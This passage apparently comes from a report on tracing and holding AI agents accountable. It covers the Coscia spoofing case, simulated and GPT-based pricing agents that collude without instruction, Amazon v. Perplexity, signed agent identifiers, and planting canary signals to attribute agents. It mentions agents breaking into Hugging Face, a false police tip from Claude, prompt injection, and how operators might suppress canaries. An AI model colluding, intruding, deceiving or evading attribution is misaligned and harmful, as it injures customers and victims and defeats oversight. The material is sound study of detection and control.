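Coscia stood out because his small orders were far more likely to trade than his large ones, by a factor of about 445 on the CME. John Redman, a director of compliance at ICE, testified that people normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader his team had examined in that period who cancelled small and large orders at completely different rates. Coscia argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so a monitor that looked only for cancellations would have flagged most of the industry.

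Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the highest ratio among the other traders was 2.64. An investigator could have calculated Coscia's figures from his records alone, but would have needed other traders' records to show that they were unusual.

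### How prosecutors proved what he intended

The statute required prosecutors to prove that when Coscia placed the large orders, he intended to cancel them. That intent distinguishes spoofing from lawful orders that a trader may also cancel. With a "fill-or-kill" order, for example, the trader wants the whole order to trade immediately and cancels it only if that is impossible.

The fill rates had a possible innocent explanation. A cautious trader might place large orders hoping someone would accept them, and withdraw them quickly to limit his losses if the market moved. Coscia's lawyers similarly argued that the orders were real and open to anyone, and pointed to thousands of completed trades. Coscia testified that cancelling the large orders reduced his risk, which he had thought was common sense.

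The design of the programs made it hard to believe that Coscia wanted the large orders to trade. The programs cancelled those orders after a set time, when the small order had traded in full, or when any large order had traded even in part. A trader who wanted to sell 100 contracts would be pleased to sell the first 20, but Coscia's software withdrew the rest after the first sale. It did not cancel the rest of a small order when part of it traded.

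The most direct evidence came from Park, who testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park understood this as an attempt to provoke other traders' algorithms. The appeals court accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but found that the evidence as a whole was more than sufficient to support the conviction. Coscia received three years in prison.

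The exchanges' records showed what the programs had done, and the cancellation rules and the programmer's testimony showed why. Coscia could not plausibly claim that the software had surprised him, because it did what he had asked for.

### What financial markets supply that other monitors lack

Coscia could be caught and convicted because trading records were complete and time-stamped, participants were registered, supervisors could see across firms, and the offence was defined by intention.

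The records let the FCA reconstruct Coscia's trades to the millisecond. In one example, he placed an order to buy 17 lots of Brent crude. The order had traded in full 234 milliseconds into the sequence. By 265 milliseconds, the program had cancelled sell orders for 261 lots, and at 579 milliseconds it sold the 17 lots for a profit of $340. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had far more text, but the transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions.

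US futures exchanges must keep an audit trail that includes changed and cancelled orders. For shares and listed options, the Consolidated Audit Trail gathers order histories from exchanges and brokers into one database. In the EU, the markets directive MiFID II and its technical rules have required trading venues to keep detailed order data since January 2018. The rules also require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, so that investigators can put events on different venues in the right order.

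Registration made it easy to find the person behind the program. *In the Matter of Panther Energy Trading LLC and Michael J. Coscia* (2013), from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), records that Coscia had been a registered floor broker since 1988 and alone controlled the trading account. But his firm, Panther, had never registered with the CFTC, and he reached ICE through a broker's direct-access service because he was not a member. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2013) found that several Panther employees had traded under six user IDs registered to Coscia, although the rules required each person to use their own. Sharing IDs mattered little here because the strategy was the owner's, but it would matter more if a company let many agents share one login and an investigator had to work out which of them had acted.

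Since then, regulators and exchanges have begun to identify programs as well as people. CME requires each order to carry an operator's ID and a marker showing whether a person or an automated system submitted it. EU trading venues must be able to identify which orders an algorithm generated, which algorithm it was, and the person responsible for it. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires people at its member firms to register if they are mainly responsible for designing share-trading algorithms. The wider internet has no general requirement of this kind, and the lawsuit Amazon v. Perplexity concerns whether an agent must identify itself.

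Investigators could see activity across firms partly because exchanges see all their own customers and partly because supervisors cooperated. Coscia had used exchanges in two countries, and the FCA worked with ICE, CME and the CFTC on the case. EU law now also requires trading venues and brokers to report suspicious orders to their national regulator. No public body has a comparable view across the companies that host AI models.

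Even with these advantages, the case moved slowly. Coscia stopped in October 2011, settled with the regulators in July 2013, was indicted in October 2014 and lost his appeal in August 2017.

Under the definition of the offence, the investigators had to determine whether Coscia meant to cancel his orders. The FCA enforced a different, civil rule against orders that create a false or misleading impression of supply, demand or price. It also found that he had acted deliberately, but used that finding mainly to decide how serious the abuse was. The difference between the two rules matters when a program does something harmful that nobody asked for.

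### Trading programs that learn to collude

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several trading programs are given an asset's true value. If that value is above the price, each program can profit by buying, but heavy buying pushes the price up and leaves less profit for all of them. A cartel would agree to buy less and share a larger profit, while competitors would buy more because each trades only for its own profit.

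The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every action in every situation. Here, the situation consisted of the previous price, the asset's previous value and its current value. After each trade, a program updated one score:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best score in the next situation)

*α* sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and *ρ* sets how much future profit counts. Each program usually chose the action with the highest score but sometimes tried one at random, less often as training went on. The programs could not communicate, and their only instruction was to seek their own profit. They still traded cautiously and earned more than competing traders would in a wide range of conditions.

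The programs sustained this through a price trigger when others did little random trading and plenty of investors ignored short-term news. They traded cautiously as long as the last price had responded only moderately to the asset's value. After a strong response, which suggested that somebody had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while. This cut everyone's profits and so worked as a punishment, although no program had a concept of punishment.

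When random trading made prices too noisy for a trigger, the programs usually colluded anyway, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose that aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8, that a program's scores start out correct, that *α* is 0.1, and that future profit does not count. One unlucky aggressive trade that loses 30 lowers the score for aggression to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. The program switches to caution and, because it now rarely experiments, may never correct the score. A lucky trade that earns 50 raises the score to 14, but the program keeps trading aggressively, and ordinary results bring the score back towards 10. Bad luck can therefore make a program permanently cautious, and when this happens to all the programs together, they all profit.

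Dou and colleagues call the price trigger "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". Both made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less accurate. A regulator could not fix the problem by changing the amount of noise in the market, because less noise strengthens the trigger and more noise strengthens the flaw.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. He is right about the ordinary meaning, which is largely the legal one too. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, meaning that the programs earn more than competitors would, and each could gain briefly by trading more aggressively at the others' expense. They also acknowledge that some earlier researchers would not count the learning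 flaw as collusion. But other investors lose money whatever the behavior is called. A better reason for caution is that these are simulations of a simple learning method, so they show that collusion can arise without instructions, but not that it is happening on any exchange.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so some economists doubt that firms would let them set prices. Language models are already trained when firms start using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent could see both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation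 or that the competitor was a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

In the researchers' main model of demand, leaving aside the currency unit, the first firm sells

*q*₁ = 100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

units when the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each unit costs 1 to supply. If both firms compete fully, the formula gives a price of about 1.47 and a profit of about 22 each per period. If a single owner controlled both, it would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. At that price, one firm could cut its price to 1.66 and earn about 41 for a single period, while the other's profit fell to 20. A firm has reason to resist this temptation only if it expects the other to retaliate.

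The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on harmless-looking wording in their instructions. Fish and colleagues reminded one group not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and told another that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Over 21 runs with each version, both groups earned more than competitors would, but the agents reminded about profit charged much more than the other group and earned close to a monopoly's profit. Some of them charged more than a monopolist would.

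To find out why, the researchers searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' written plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because a model's stated reasons can be misleading, Fish and colleagues also tested whether the words affected its behaviour. They restarted the simulations from early periods, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and found that the agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such plans raise prices, but it does not prove that they explain most of the effect, since few of the original sentences mentioned price wars. The price records add some support, because the agents tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods.

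In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2, so the behaviour was not limited to an old model. It also persisted when demand changed randomly and when different pricing agents were paired. Firms are beginning to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as adopters, but do not claim that any of them has colluded.

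Other experiments have produced collusion that a comparison of prices might miss. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which firms run by language models, each selling several products, divided the market without communicating by concentrating on different goods. It also cites Affonso (2026), who found that a shopping platform and its sellers can separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The platform and its sellers are not competitors, so an investigator looking for rivals with matching prices would not detect this.

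### Why complete records may not prove a crime

An investigator who had every price, instruction and agent's note from the experiment by Fish and colleagues would find nothing like Coscia's request for a decoy. The prices would show a pattern that harms customers, but the instructions would show that each of the two firms asked for profit, as firms do. The notes would include advice that a human manager may lawfully follow, such as avoiding "drastic price drops".

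The investigator would have even less evidence in the simulations by Dou and colleagues. A Q-learning program's full record is a table of scores. The table would show that cautious trading scored higher than aggressive trading, and the trading history might show that this began with a few unlucky trades. No person chose that outcome, and the programs contain no rule like Coscia's instruction to cancel the large orders as soon as one began to trade.

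US law on price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors, and where evidence of one is missing, there may never have been an agreement. Daniel Glad, then acting head of criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, discussed such cases in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. According to a lawyers' summary of the same title on Mondaq, he argued that criminal law can reach collusion through algorithms, but prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed. Glad also warned companies that "the model did it" would not count as compliance. Firms therefore need to understand their pricing software, but the warning does not remove the need to prove an agreement.

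According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* (2026), no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. David Topkins, an online poster seller prosecuted in 2015, had agreed prices with competitors and used software to carry out the agreement, but his case ended in a plea deal. As in Coscia's case, people had decided what the software was for. The Justice Department later considered criminal charges over algorithmic pricing by housing managers but brought a civil case instead.

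### Proposals for detecting and prohibiting it

If the records don't contain an agreement, investigators can examine the software. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that the law prohibit certain kinds of pricing algorithm outright. Investigators would read the code or feed the algorithm invented market data to see how it responded, for instance whether it punished a competitor for cutting its price.

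Such a test might catch the price trigger that Dou and colleagues found, but it would miss programs that collude through a learning flaw, because they don't punish anyone. It would also be less reliable for language models. A model that passes with one set of instructions may fail after its operator adds a sentence about protecting profit, so investigators would have to test it with the instructions the firm used. For the same reason, a ban on instructions that mention collusion would achieve little. Restarting an agent from its stored state, as Fish and colleagues did, suits this kind of investigation well if the firm has kept the agent's notes and the provider still runs the same version of the model.

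Another approach is to audit the results. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test of the data that a seller's algorithm collects. Roughly, a seller fails if it could have earned more by replacing a particular price with another one every time it charged it. In the example above, a firm that keeps charging 1.92 would fail because it could earn about 7 more in profit each period by cutting to 1.66. The audit does not depend on how the collusion arose, so it could also catch an overcautious learner. But it would also flag an honest firm with a badly designed algorithm, and failing it would not prove an agreement. Sellers would also have to collect enough evidence about how customers respond to other prices.

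Current legal advice makes outside scrutiny harder. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that tells clients not to publicly disclose information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs might treat the disclosure as communication with competitors. A confidential filing with a regulator would avoid this problem, much as a trader can identify an algorithm to an exchange without revealing it to other traders.

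Marketplaces could also make collusion less profitable without proving that it took place. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules an online platform could adopt to protect customers, such as showing a product more prominently when its seller cuts the price. A seller then gains more by undercutting the others. This works only where a platform controls what customers see and wants lower prices.

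The most far-reaching reform would regulate the outcome and no longer require an agreement. The civil rule that the FCA applied to Coscia is a partial precedent, since it concerned the impression his orders created. Extending this idea to prices would be harder, because outside a simulation nobody has the formula for demand. A trader or manager therefore can't easily tell whether a price is above the competitive level, even though a trader can tell whether he means to fill an order and a manager knows whether she has made a deal with a competitor.

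## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether an agent must identify itself

Every order on a futures exchange carries the ID of the person responsible for it, but a request from an AI agent to an ordinary website can look just like one from the agent's user. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission. Amazon says the agent passed as an ordinary browser. An appeals court has since found that Amazon would probably lose under US anti-hacking law, but it did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself.

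### How the shopping agent works

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the browser to follow on the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's computer, under the customer's login. Perplexity said that login details stay on users' machines and never reach its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*).

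In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter sent on 31 October, Amazon told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and to identify its agents openly. Browsers send a user-agent string with each request, a line of text that names the browser and its version. Comet's resemblance to Chrome is weaker evidence of deceit than Amazon's wording suggests, because many browsers, including Comet, are built on the same open-source code as Chrome and send similar strings. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity also declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, which is harder to explain as a technical accident.

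Both companies had commercial motives. Amazon was developing its own shopping agents, and Perplexity accused it of wanting to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. Perplexity knew that Amazon could block its agent if Amazon could recognise it.

Amazon also made a security argument. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, researchers at Brave Software and LayerX found weaknesses in Comet between August and October 2025 that could let attackers steal users' login details. One method was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. When researchers report such a weakness, a shop can't take extra care with the agent's visits unless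 it can recognise the agent.

### What "without authorization" means

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law that prosecutors use against hackers and under which victims can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or went beyond the access it was allowed, and thereby obtained information. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

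The CFAA does not define "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database, which broke his department's rules. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because his login entitled him to see those records regardless of his reason for looking.

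The Assistant's case is difficult because both the customer who owns the account and the company that owns the computers might be able to authorize access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had given their Facebook logins to a service that collected their social media accounts in one place. Facebook told the service to stop, but it continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that the continued access was unauthorized, because a site can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their logins.

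Judge Maxine Chesney applied the same reasoning on 9 March 2026. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, she found that Perplexity probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, barred the agent from the site and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained. The appeal court suspended her order within days.

Critics thought the judge had treated a breach of contract as hacking. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that failing to identify an agent is at most a breach of Amazon's conditions of use, and that *Van Buren* ruled out basing a CFAA claim on such a breach. The first point is persuasive, but the second goes too far, because the Supreme Court left open in a footnote whether contracts and policies can make access unauthorized or only technical barriers can. Besides publishing its conditions,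 Amazon had also sent a letter and tried to block the agent.

### The appeal ruling

On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted the ban. They concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not decide the question of authorization.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges first found that only the user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers did not. They then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to gain access, and concluded that the user had gained access with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself could not have accessed anything in the legal sense, because the statute punishes people and the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory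 purposes", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

The customer's permission therefore mattered for a different reason in each court. Chesney considered whether it could replace Amazon's consent and found that it could not. The appeal judges treated the customer's request to the Assistant as evidence of who was entering the site. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested instead that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then goes in, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. If the panel had adopted that view, the case would have looked much more like *Power Ventures*.

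The judges also worried that if Perplexity's access to Amazon was illegal, a shopper who asked for its help might be an accomplice to a federal crime. Courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The panel applied this rule even though Amazon's claim was civil, because "access" has to mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases.

Amazon's best reply was the example of a customer who tells the Assistant to "order paper towels" without mentioning Amazon. Perplexity's software chooses the shop, uses her stored login and clicks through the secured pages, so Amazon argues that she never decided to visit its site. The full court declined to reconsider the ruling on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, but the example exposes a weakness in the ruling, which gives great weight to whose machine sends the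 request and much less to who chose the destination. Two agents that behave identically could get different legal results if one runs in the customer's browser and the other on its provider's servers.

Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit. This is sensible legal advice, but it makes monitoring harder because it encourages companies to route agent traffic through customers' computers, where a site has the most trouble telling an agent from a person.

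It is also unsettled how much an agent's provider can do for its users before it becomes responsible. Commenting on the ruling alongside McCarthy, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued a company called RMG. The facts are murky, but as he understands them, RMG supplied software to ticket brokers and relayed their purchase requests through its own network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what a provider does for its users and to hold it responsible if it does too much.

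### What Amazon can still do

Amazon went back to the trial court with a new allegation that Perplexity told the appeal court something inconsistent with its own servers' activity (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December, a judge cut parts of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's directly when customers use the Assistant on those devices, the August ruling will lose its main factual basis.

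Amazon could also turn to contract law, since the appeal judges said in a footnote that it could still regulate access through its terms of service. But IAPP points out that Amazon's conditions on agents apply to the customers who use them, not to companies like Perplexity. To enforce those conditions, Amazon would have to sue or shut out people who are trying to buy things.

Perplexity itself might face a claim for interfering with somebody else's contract. In September 2026, a judge allowed the discussion site Reddit to continue with such a claim against Anthropic, which it accuses of copying users' posts to train Claude. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) says it was enough at that stage for Reddit to allege that Anthropic carried on after learning that it lacked permission. Amazon could cite its own letter to make a similar allegation. Such a claim would at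 most make Perplexity liable to Amazon, and would not make an unlabelled visit a crime.

### An agent that acts for no user

The August ruling depends on a customer having asked the agent to act, but no customer asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face or the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI had started them itself, on its own computers. Cyprus Mail notes in a survey of the legal questions that the decision involved agents acting for people, not fully autonomous models.

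The ruling gives a developer that runs an agent for its own purposes less protection than it might seem to. If an agent is only a tool, courts have to identify who is using it, and when there is no customer, the obvious candidate is the company that started the agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) identifies two facts that could have changed the result for Perplexity: more control over its agent, and direct contact between its servers and Amazon's. Both are more likely when a developer runs an agent for itself.

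The CFAA covers only intentional access, so the developer could still argue that it never intended the agent to enter anyone's system. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel did not need to answer that question because it had found that a person chose to shop.

The break-in at Hugging Face came a month after that hearing. The judges had called Amazon's evidence of cyber risk weak, and Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether they would have reached a different view if they had considered the break-in. It probably should not have changed their view much, because OpenAI's agents were running a hacking test with their usual safeguards off, and their behavior there is little evidence of the risk from a shopping assistant.

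### How a signed request identifies an agent

A user-agent string can't prove who sent a request, because anyone can copy it. A digital signature is much harder to fake, because producing one requires a secret number. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for signing web requests. Engineers have since been adapting it for bots and agents.

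Suppose a company, Acme, runs shopping agents. It creates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one secret as its private key, and publishes the other on its website as its public key. Before an agent sends a request, Acme's software lists the details the signature will protect, such as the address of the shop, the current time and an expiry time a few minutes later. It condenses this list into a number called a digest, uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature, and attaches the signature to the request. The shop calculates the digest itself and uses Acme's public key to check that the signature matches.

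RSA is one of the methods the standard allows. In an example with very small numbers, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 33. If the digest is 4, raising it to the power of 7 gives 16,384, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The shop raises 16 to the power of 3, gets 4,096, and finds a remainder of 4, which matches the digest. If somebody had altered the request so that its digest was 5, the check would fail. Anybody could work out a private key this small, but real ones have hundreds of digits.

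Acme's signature covers the address and expiry time, so a thief who copies the request can't use it at another shop or the next day. Adding a number that Acme uses only once lets the shop reject a second copy sent in the few minutes before the request expires.

A valid signature proves that somebody with Acme's private key signed this request. It does not show which model chose the action, what the customer asked for, or whether a hidden instruction on a web page had taken over the agent, since a hijacked agent still produces valid signatures.

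Signing is harder for an agent like the Assistant, which works through a browser on the customer's computer. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of Comet, somebody would soon extract it. Perplexity could instead give each copy its own short-lived key, or have its servers sign each request and return the signature to the browser. Signing on its servers would involve Perplexity more closely in every visit to Amazon, which might weaken its argument that the customer is the visitor. A law that required identification should therefore say that signing a request does not by itself count as access.

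### Identifiers and logins

A login identifies the account in use, while an agent identifier shows which software is using the account and which company is behind it. Amazon could see a valid login but no agent identifier. Judge Tung compared the login to a door key and the identifier to a badge worn by whoever is holding the key.

A third credential, a delegation token, records what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and no single credential serves all of these purposes. With a delegation token, a customer might let an agent read her order history and spend up to $50 without giving it her password.

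| Credential | What it tells the site | Who issues it | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's login | Which account is in use | The site | The site or the customer |
| Signed agent identifier | Which company's agent sent the request | The company, or a body that vouches for it | The issuer |
| Delegation token | What the customer allows the agent to do | The site, with the customer's approval | The customer or the site |
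| Registry entry | Who is legally responsible for the agent | A registrar | The registrar |

Companies also struggle to identify agents on their own networks. In a survey published in March 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 68% of 228 respondents could not clearly tell the actions of AI agents from those of staff. The sample is small, and respondents may have differed over what "clearly" means. But these organisations control their networks and can decide which accounts their agents use, while a website that sees only incoming requests has less information for telling agents from people.

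If an agent uses an employee's login to copy a customer database, the log will show the employee's name. An investigator who trusts the log may accuse the wrong person, and an employee who did copy the database can blame the agent. Giving every agent its own credentials would remove much of this doubt, at least inside a company that can require it.

### Who would issue and revoke identifiers

The cheapest system lets each company publish its own keys. This ties a request to whoever controls a web address, which is useful if the address belongs to a well-known company. But a fraudster can register a new address in minutes and sign valid requests from it. Sites would want somebody to check who controls the address, as certificate authorities already do for some websites.

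An issuer revokes a key by marking it invalid or removing it from its published list. A site that has saved an old copy of the list may keep accepting the key until it checks again, so short-lived keys are safer. The issuer must also decide how many agents share a key. If Acme used one key for a million customers' agents, revoking it over one fraud would cut off all of them. A separate key for each customer would let Acme stop only the offender, but would also let sites recognise each customer on every visit, even if she never logged in.

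Neither arrangement settles legal responsibility. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that today's protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it to act. One company may have built the agent, another hired it out, and a third told it what to buy. They propose a registry that ties each agent to one or more identified people or companies. Each entry would come with machine-readable rules that software would check as the agent acts.

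A registry's immediate benefit to an investigator would be a name to contact. Hugging Face could have used one to find out whose agents had attacked it only if those agents had been carrying identifiers, which is unlikely for agents working through a hijacked program. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and testing it in practice as one of the open questions.

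Official US work on this is at an early stage. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper in February 2026 covering identity and authorization standards for agents. David Soto, head of security at Trellix, described the government's efforts as "barely starting".

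### Should sites refuse agents without identifiers?

Criminals have no reason to identify their agents, but a voluntary system would still narrow the search by labeling honest ones. Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits from agents, of which 100 are criminal. If 95% of the honest visits carry an identifier and none of the criminal ones do, only 5,095 visits remain unidentified. Criminal visits then make up about 2% of the visits that need checking, up from 0.1%.

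This calculation assumes that the site can tell unidentified agents from people, which Amazon found difficult when it tried and failed to block the Assistant. If the site also receives 1,000,000 visits from people and mistakes 1% of them for agents, it will wrongly suspect 10,000 people, about twice the number of unidentified agents. A shop that refused everyone it suspected would turn away far more customers than criminals.

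Refusing unidentified agents works better on interfaces meant only for software. Many companies offer one, and can reject any request there that lacks a valid signature. A bank or an exchange can go further, because it already requires its human customers to identify themselves. But an agent turned away from the software interface can try the public website, as Chan and colleagues warned in 2024.

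Theft is a more serious objection for investigators, because a stolen key makes a crime look like the work of an honest company. Agents are good at finding credentials, as the break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face showed. An issuer can limit the damage by keeping private keys in hardware they can't be copied from and by recording every signature it makes. If a shop received a signed request missing from Acme's records, both companies would know somebody else had the key. But if a thief got Acme's own software to sign the request, it would appear in Acme's records and the investigator would be misled.

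Anonymity also has lawful uses. A journalist or researcher who wants to know whether a shop shows different prices to different people can't announce the test in advance. The Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* calls the August ruling a victory for independent journalism and research and for users' control over their own information. An identifier would also make it easy for a dominant shop to exclude rival agents while admitting its own.

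The issuer of an identifier could confirm to sites that a registered person answers for the agent, and disclose that person's name only under a court order. This would protect a researcher from the shop she is studying, though not from the issuer or the government. Sites could also leave public pages open to everyone and require identifiers only for actions such as paying or changing an account.

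Even that compromise fails for the form through which Claude gave Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. The form lets people leave their names blank, which a frightened witness may need to do, even though a site might want proof of who is responsible for evidence submitted in a murder case. A rule that only agents must identify themselves would not have stopped the tip, because an agent that doesn't identify itself looks like a witness who wants to stay anonymous.

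## Tracing an agent to its account with planted signals

Even an agent that carries no identifier may be traceable, because what it reads usually passes through the company that hosts its model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorised body plant distinctive signals, called canaries, in material the agent is about to read, and that the model provider search its logs for them. In the paper's experiments, a planted string of random characters identified the right session almost every time, as long as the operator did nothing to remove it. Signals carried by the meaning of a text are harder to remove, but they match many innocent customers' sessions.

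### The attribution problem

Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution as using an observed interaction to identify the operator responsible for deploying the agent. Their method is meant to find the operator's account with the model provider and involves five parties.

| Party | Role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Builds and runs the agent, and pays for the model through an account | The agent's instructions, tools and local records |
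| Agent | Sends what it reads to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses | Its outward behaviour does not reliably point to anyone |
| Model provider | Hosts the model | Every input and output, with the time and the account |
| Victim | Suffers the harm, as a person or a receiving system | The agent's messages or requests |
| Authority | Investigates for the victim and may ask the provider for a search | The victim's report and the signals it has planted |

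The victim of an agent's attack doesn't know which account ran the agent, and the provider, which has the account records, can't see what happened on the victim's server. If the victim reports only that an agent attacked it at noon, the provider has nothing distinctive to search for, because a great many sessions may have been running then.

The usual clues don't identify the account behind an agent. A network address may lead only to a rented or hijacked machine. A watermark in the agent's messages could at best show which model wrote them, and thousands of customers may use the same model. A planted signal works because the authority knows exactly what it planted and when, and the provider can search its logs for that signal.

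### From a planted file to an account

Suppose an AI agent is copying files from a hospital's server. The hospital calls the national cybersecurity agency, which has an arrangement with several model providers. The agency adds a file with a long random name to a folder the agent will probably open next, and sets a trigger to record when something reads the folder.

At 14:02 the agent lists the folder. Its software sends the list to the model to choose the next step, so the random name enters the provider's log. The agency then asks each provider to search sessions active between 14:00 and 14:05. One provider finds the name in a single session and looks up the account.

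If the operator seems unaware of the problem, the provider can send a warning or suspend the session without identifying the operator to anyone outside the company. If the act looks criminal, the authority can seek the account details through the courts.

An authority can plant a signal directly if the agent talks to people, for instance by mentioning an invented case number to a scam agent on the phone. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go. An agent that harasses one person will return to the same inbox, and an agent working through a staff directory will probably write to the next name on the list. Predicting the next target is much harder when an agent attacks organisations of a certain kind. Chocron and colleagues did not fully test such predictions, because they controlled the material their agents read.

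A planted signal can be lexical or semantic. A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a file name or reference code, which the provider finds by ordinary text search. A semantic canary is a pattern of meaning or style, such as a habit of asking rhetorical questions or the kind of organisation a web page seems to belong to. The provider needs a classifier trained to recognise the pattern. Rewording a text can destroy an exact string but often preserves the text's meaning.

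A random string is enough when the operator is not trying to hide. If the operator is trying to hide, the authority plants several signals that are part of the content the agent needs for its task. It lists *n* plausible signals, secretly picks *k* of them at random, and tells the provider which ones. The provider reports a match if a session contains at least *m* of the *k*.

The secret draw protects the method even if an operator knows the full list. Suppose the list has 50 signals, the authority draws 25, and the provider requires 18. An operator who manages to suppress 8 signals from the list escapes only if all 8 happen to be among the 25 drawn. The probability is

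(25 × 24 × … × 18) / (50 × 49 × … × 43),

or about 0.2%. Chocron and colleagues give 0.38%, using an approximation. An operator who suppressed half the list would almost always escape, but the agent would probably lose a lot of information it needed.

### How many innocent sessions match

Signals can also occur in unrelated sessions by chance. If each of five signals occurs in 10% of unrelated sessions, and the signals are independent, all five occur together in 1 in 100,000 unrelated sessions (0.1⁵). A search window of 50,000 sessions would then contain 0.5 false matches on average. With seven signals, the average falls to 0.005.

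But a provider that insists on every signal will miss the right session if the agent's software drops one of them. In general, if a session contains each signal with probability *p*, the chance that it contains at least *m* of *k* is the sum of

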